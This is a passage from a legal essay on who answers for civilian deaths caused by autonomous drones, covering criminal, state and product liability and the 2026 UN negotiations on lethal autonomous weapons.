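The distinction is sensible for errors that stay hidden, but a programmer who has seen the test results can't blame the data. Once the tests showed that the howitzer drone attacked one harvester in 20, everyone who read them could foresee a farmer's death, regardless of who had labelled the pictures. Bo also acknowledges that "programmer" is a simplification. Many people build such a system, including data labellers and component makers, and it may be hard to find one whose own contribution amounts to a crime.

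Even an engineer who passes Bo's threshold would not be a war criminal in the hidden-fault version, because he didn't intend the deaths. A national court might convict him of negligent homicide, if its law covers a killing in a foreign war. He would face far greater legal risk if the colonel had asked him to add buses to the list and explained why. But the ICC convicts a person of aiding a crime only if he acted for the purpose of making it easier, so the engineer could argue in his defence that he only wanted to keep his customer happy. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only that the helper knew he was helping the crime.

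Prosecutors may prefer easier targets. Bo notes that the criminal investigation into Uber over its test car's fatal crash ended in March 2019, but the safety driver later faced charges.

### After the link is lost

The American law professor Michael Schmitt holds that existing law deals with autonomous weapons well enough. In his view, the people who program a weapon and those who decide to use it answer for their decisions, even if nobody controls the individual attack. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, Ford, a US Army lawyer, similarly argues that current law is sufficient for most types of autonomous weapon, and that whether a weapon complies with the law depends on the particular system and how people use it.

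Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, disagrees, mainly because of drones that fly without a link. Once the enemy jams a drone, people can be held liable only on the basis of what they did before launch, when they chose a category of target but never saw the actual one. Nobody can check afterwards what the drone detected, so human control becomes an illusion. He argues that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, and that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to be prosecuted.

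The loss of the link matters less than this suggests. Gunners can't recall a shell either, and the law has long judged them by what they knew when they fired. The colonel in the deliberate version is guilty whether or not the drone had a radio, and the colonel who ignored the limit made his bad decision before take-off. In the hidden-fault version, nobody in the unit would have been guilty of a war crime even if the link had worked, unless someone saw the bus and deliberately let the attack go on.

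A working link does add a duty to call off an attack when it becomes clear that the target is civilian. An attacker needs both a picture of the target and a way to send the command to do that. This is a reason to judge the launch more strictly when the drone will fly alone, and existing law already allows it. A court can ask whether a commander who knew he could not intervene took enough care over the area, the time and the traffic.

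Castellanos-Jankiewicz is more persuasive about evidence. In the bus strike, the prosecutor had a log. If the drone leaves no record, she may be unable to tell the three versions apart, and a criminal court must then acquit even a guilty colonel.

He also asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, where the operators had selected propane tanks and not people. A prosecutor may not need to answer that, because intentionally attacking a civilian object is a separate war crime. If the petrol station was civilian and the operators knew it, aiming at its tanks would be enough. The ICC has jurisdiction over crimes on Ukrainian territory, whatever the suspect's nationality, but getting Russian suspects into court would be a separate difficulty.

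More fundamentally, he argues that soldiers have handed so much of their thinking to machines that the soldier who makes a deliberate choice is becoming a legal fiction. That may be true of an officer who reviews hundreds of software proposals a day, but not of the colonel, who chose to fly through smoke.

### The state's responsibility

A state answers for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including one that involves AI (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026). An act is internationally wrongful if it is attributable to the state and breaches one of the state's obligations.

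Attribution is easy in all three versions. The standard statement of the rules, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, treats the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, as the state's own. This holds even when members of the army exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If the government had ordered the colonel to protect the evacuees, his attack on the bus would still be the state's. Additional Protocol I similarly makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

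Attributing an army's actions to its state does not require showing that the state controlled the machine. Malik and colleagues explain that some writers ask for this because they confuse it with the test of "effective control", which applies to people outside the state, such as a militia that a government finances. The International Court of Justice applied that test strictly in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, and found that even choosing a militia's targets and planning its operations was not enough. The test would matter if a private group had launched the howitzer drone with the state's encouragement.

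Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees that today's weapons raise no special problem here, because a commander authorises their use. She suggests that if armies field weapons that can rewrite their own operating rules, the law should treat those weapons as agents of the state, much like state organs. That would stop a government from arguing that the machine had acted on its own.

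### Whether an honest mistake is a breach

Breach is the harder requirement. The deliberate attack obviously breaches the principle of distinction. The flight through smoke almost certainly breaches the duty to take precautions, even if the colonel committed no crime. The hidden fault is different because the army did everything the law requires beforehand.

Pacholska tests the question using the case of a military base with an automatic defence system. The system looks for people who carry weapons, come within a set distance and ignore warnings. One night, villagers fleeing an attack run towards the base, carrying machetes for self-defence. They ignore the lights and loudspeakers. In one variant, the commander asks his sentries, who confirm that the group looks hostile, and he authorises fire. In the other, the system fires by itself.

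Lawyers disagree about whether the state broke the law if the commander took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake. Some read the principle of distinction as objective, so an attack on civilians breaches it whatever anyone believed. They point out that the treaty's definition of the crime includes wilfulness, but its basic rule does not. Others reply that directing an attack at someone implies some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake removes. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view in practice, including a 2005 decision by the commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia.

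She rejects one popular argument for that view. States often pay the families of people they kill by mistake without admitting liability, and some scholars infer that such mistakes are lawful. But states pay in the same way for obvious violations, so the payments are weak evidence that the mistakes were lawful. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, for example, the United States agreed in a 1996 settlement to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal responsibility.

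The hidden fault is even further from a breach than the machete case, because the sentries chose to fire at those people, whereas nobody in the colonel's unit chose to attack the bus. On the second view, the state therefore owes the families nothing. On the first view, its lawyers might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes compliance impossible. That plea fails if the state caused the situation or had accepted the risk. The state bought the software, approved it and never tested what happens when the signal drops, so it would have trouble calling the fault an outside event.

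A victim's family may get nothing even when a state has clearly broken the law. International courts need a state's consent to hear a case against it, individuals usually can't bring one, and national courts often hold that foreign governments are immune.

### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 handling such cases the way national law handles accidents. A driver who carelessly injures a pedestrian may have to pay damages even if he has committed no crime, because he has committed a tort, or civil wrong. Crootof argued that states should likewise be liable for "war torts", serious violations of the law of war involving autonomous weapons, even if no one can prove that a person intended them. She later argued for also compensating civilians harmed in lawful attacks.

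Space law has a precedent in a 1972 convention, which makes a state that launches an object into space absolutely liable for the damage the object does on the ground. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada did not have to show that any Soviet engineer had been careless. The Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

A strict liability rule would make the state pay in all three versions of the bus example. The families would not have to find the faulty target list or prove what the colonel was thinking. The state would also have a financial reason to test how the weapon behaves when it loses its signal.

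One objection is that states would never agree, or would agree and not pay. The space convention suggests that they sometimes accept such rules, but armies kill civilians far more often than satellites fall on people.

A rule covering only autonomous weapons could also lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose a state owes $200,000 for each civilian its autonomous drones wrongly kill, but nothing for those its artillery wrongly kills. If drones wrongly kill one civilian in every 100 attacks and artillery kills three, the state saves $200,000 per 100 attacks by using artillery, even though it kills more civilians. Applying the rule to all weapons would fix this, and Crootof's later proposal comes closer to doing so, but it would be much more expensive for governments.

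Some critics fear that states would treat payment as permission to do what the law prohibits. A rich state might see dead civilians as a running cost, and money might replace prosecution even for deliberate killings. This is a good argument against offering payment in exchange for dropping charges, but not against payment where there is nobody to charge, which is where Crootof's proposal would help most.

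### Weapon makers and their defences

In many countries a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. A product can be defective because one item departed from its design, the design was unreasonably dangerous, or the maker failed to warn about a danger. These rules could cover a defect such as leftover target lists if they treat software as a product, as a revised EU directive expressly does for products sold from 9 December 2026.

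Makers of weapons have defences that makers of toasters lack. The best-known comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the US Supreme Court considered the death of a Marine helicopter pilot. He had survived a crash at sea but drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the water. The court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions. They work out differently for different faults in the drone:

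| Condition | Leftover target list | Attacks one harvester in 20, as the tests showed | Danger the maker knew of and hid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government approved reasonably precise specifications | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product conformed to them | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Maker warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't | Knew of none | Yes | No |
| Defence succeeds | No | Probably | No |

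The distinction between a malfunction and a design fault therefore affects who bears the victims' losses. The maker loses this defence if the drone departed from its specification. But if the specification was bad and officials had approved it, the maker is probably protected, and the victims bear their own losses unless the state chooses to pay.

The bus passengers' families might lose anyway. Relatives of those killed in the *Vincennes* disaster sued the United States and several companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. It reasoned that, under American law, no one owes a duty of care to people the military targets in combat, even by mistake. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends to contractors, particularly those that depart from the military's instructions.

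A decent argument for protecting contractors is that the government decides how safe a weapon should be, and that suppliers who had to insure against every wartime death would pass the cost on to taxpayers. But the argument is weakest for the leftover list, which no official asked for.

### Chips and AI models

Liability is harder to justify the less a supplier had to do with making the weapon. A general-purpose minicomputer like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drones does not become defective just because somebody builds it into a weapon. American product law generally holds a component maker liable only if the component was defective or the maker took a substantial part in building it into the dangerous product.

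Lawyers have therefore looked for carelessness in how companies sell their chips. In December 2025, Ukrainian victims of missile and drone attacks sued Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments in Texas, alleging that the companies had negligently let their products reach Russian weapons makers through resellers. The companies had stopped selling to Russia in 2022. Plaintiffs in such cases have to show that the company could have traced the buyers and that tracing them would have kept the chips out of the weapon. This is difficult when thousands of shops resell the part. Export controls are more promising because a government can penalise a forbidden sale without linking it to a particular death.

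AI models that write code for weapons raise a newer problem. In September 2026, the Guardian reported Anthropic's account that Russian developers had used AI to build software for kamikaze drones. If such a drone killed a family and investigators traced part of its code to a commercial AI model, the developers would still have chosen the purpose, tested the code and put it in a weapon. A court would probably therefore compare the model's provider to the seller of a programming textbook or a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run.

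Unlike a textbook's publisher, a company that runs a model on its own servers may be able to see requests for target-recognition code and close the account. If it recognised what a customer was building and kept serving them, it would be much closer to an accomplice. A company can't see requests or cut off users once people have downloaded a model it released publicly, and Anthropic couldn't do so for the versions it delivered to the Pentagon.

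Punishing companies only for what they actually knew would reward them for not looking. A provider that searches for drone developers and publishes what it finds would create evidence against itself, while a competitor that never checks could truthfully say it didn't know. A better rule would require whatever monitoring is reasonable for that kind of company and protect companies that act promptly on what they discover.

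The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, so it cannot try a company. It could in theory try an executive for aiding a war crime, but a prosecutor would have to show that the executive supplied the chip or the model in order to aid the crime.

### What the UN experts agreed

The December 2025 draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) addresses accountability mainly by restating existing law. It provides that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible at all times for their decisions about these weapons. States must ensure individual accountability for using them, including by operating them within a responsible human chain of command. They must also suppress violations and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents and act on them. The draft also recommends understandable controls, clear instructions and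 proper training.

This would have helped an investigator get records and witnesses. It would not have changed the outcome in any version of the bus strike, because under the draft responsibility follows "applicable international law". The draft does not make recklessness sufficient for a war crime or require payment for unintended faults. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), a comment on this part of the draft, argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. That is plausible for individuals, but a state can owe compensation for a weapon that nobody controlled.

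At their final meeting, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, delegates argued over the wording of the passage on investigations. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records part of the debate. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal". The word matters because an army that investigates itself may favour a convenient finding. Ukraine said that the duty to suppress and investigate violations did not belong exclusively to a state's internal jurisdiction, while Mozambique wanted each state to determine its own mechanisms.

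Britain objected to a requirement that the weapons be "traceable". Its delegate said the term generally refers to reconstructing how an AI system produced its output, and proposed mentioning only explainability. Campaigners might hope the requirement means tracing an attack to an accountable person, but if Britain is right about the usual meaning, a state could satisfy it by keeping a perfect record of the drone's calculations, even if it had no record of who authorised the flight.

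Türkiye said none of the agreed elements creates new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the adopted report for leaving a gap where nobody can observe the weapon, and for assigning no responsibility to the technology companies that build it. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said the report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

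### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The states that belong to the weapons convention met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They will decide only after that whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

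A bloc of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. But the convention works by consensus among 128 members. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, also lists Israel among the opponents. It describes negotiators arguing for hours over a few words, after Russia's procedural objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November.

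The Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". These reactions are compatible because the group has a mandate to write an instrument, but any one of the 128 states can block it or insist that it stay voluntary.

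For at least the next two years, a court judging a strike like the one on the bus will apply existing law. Some observers and former officers want states to consider a process outside the convention. Campaigners against anti-personnel mines took that route and obtained a binding ban in 1997, but the United States and Russia never joined it.
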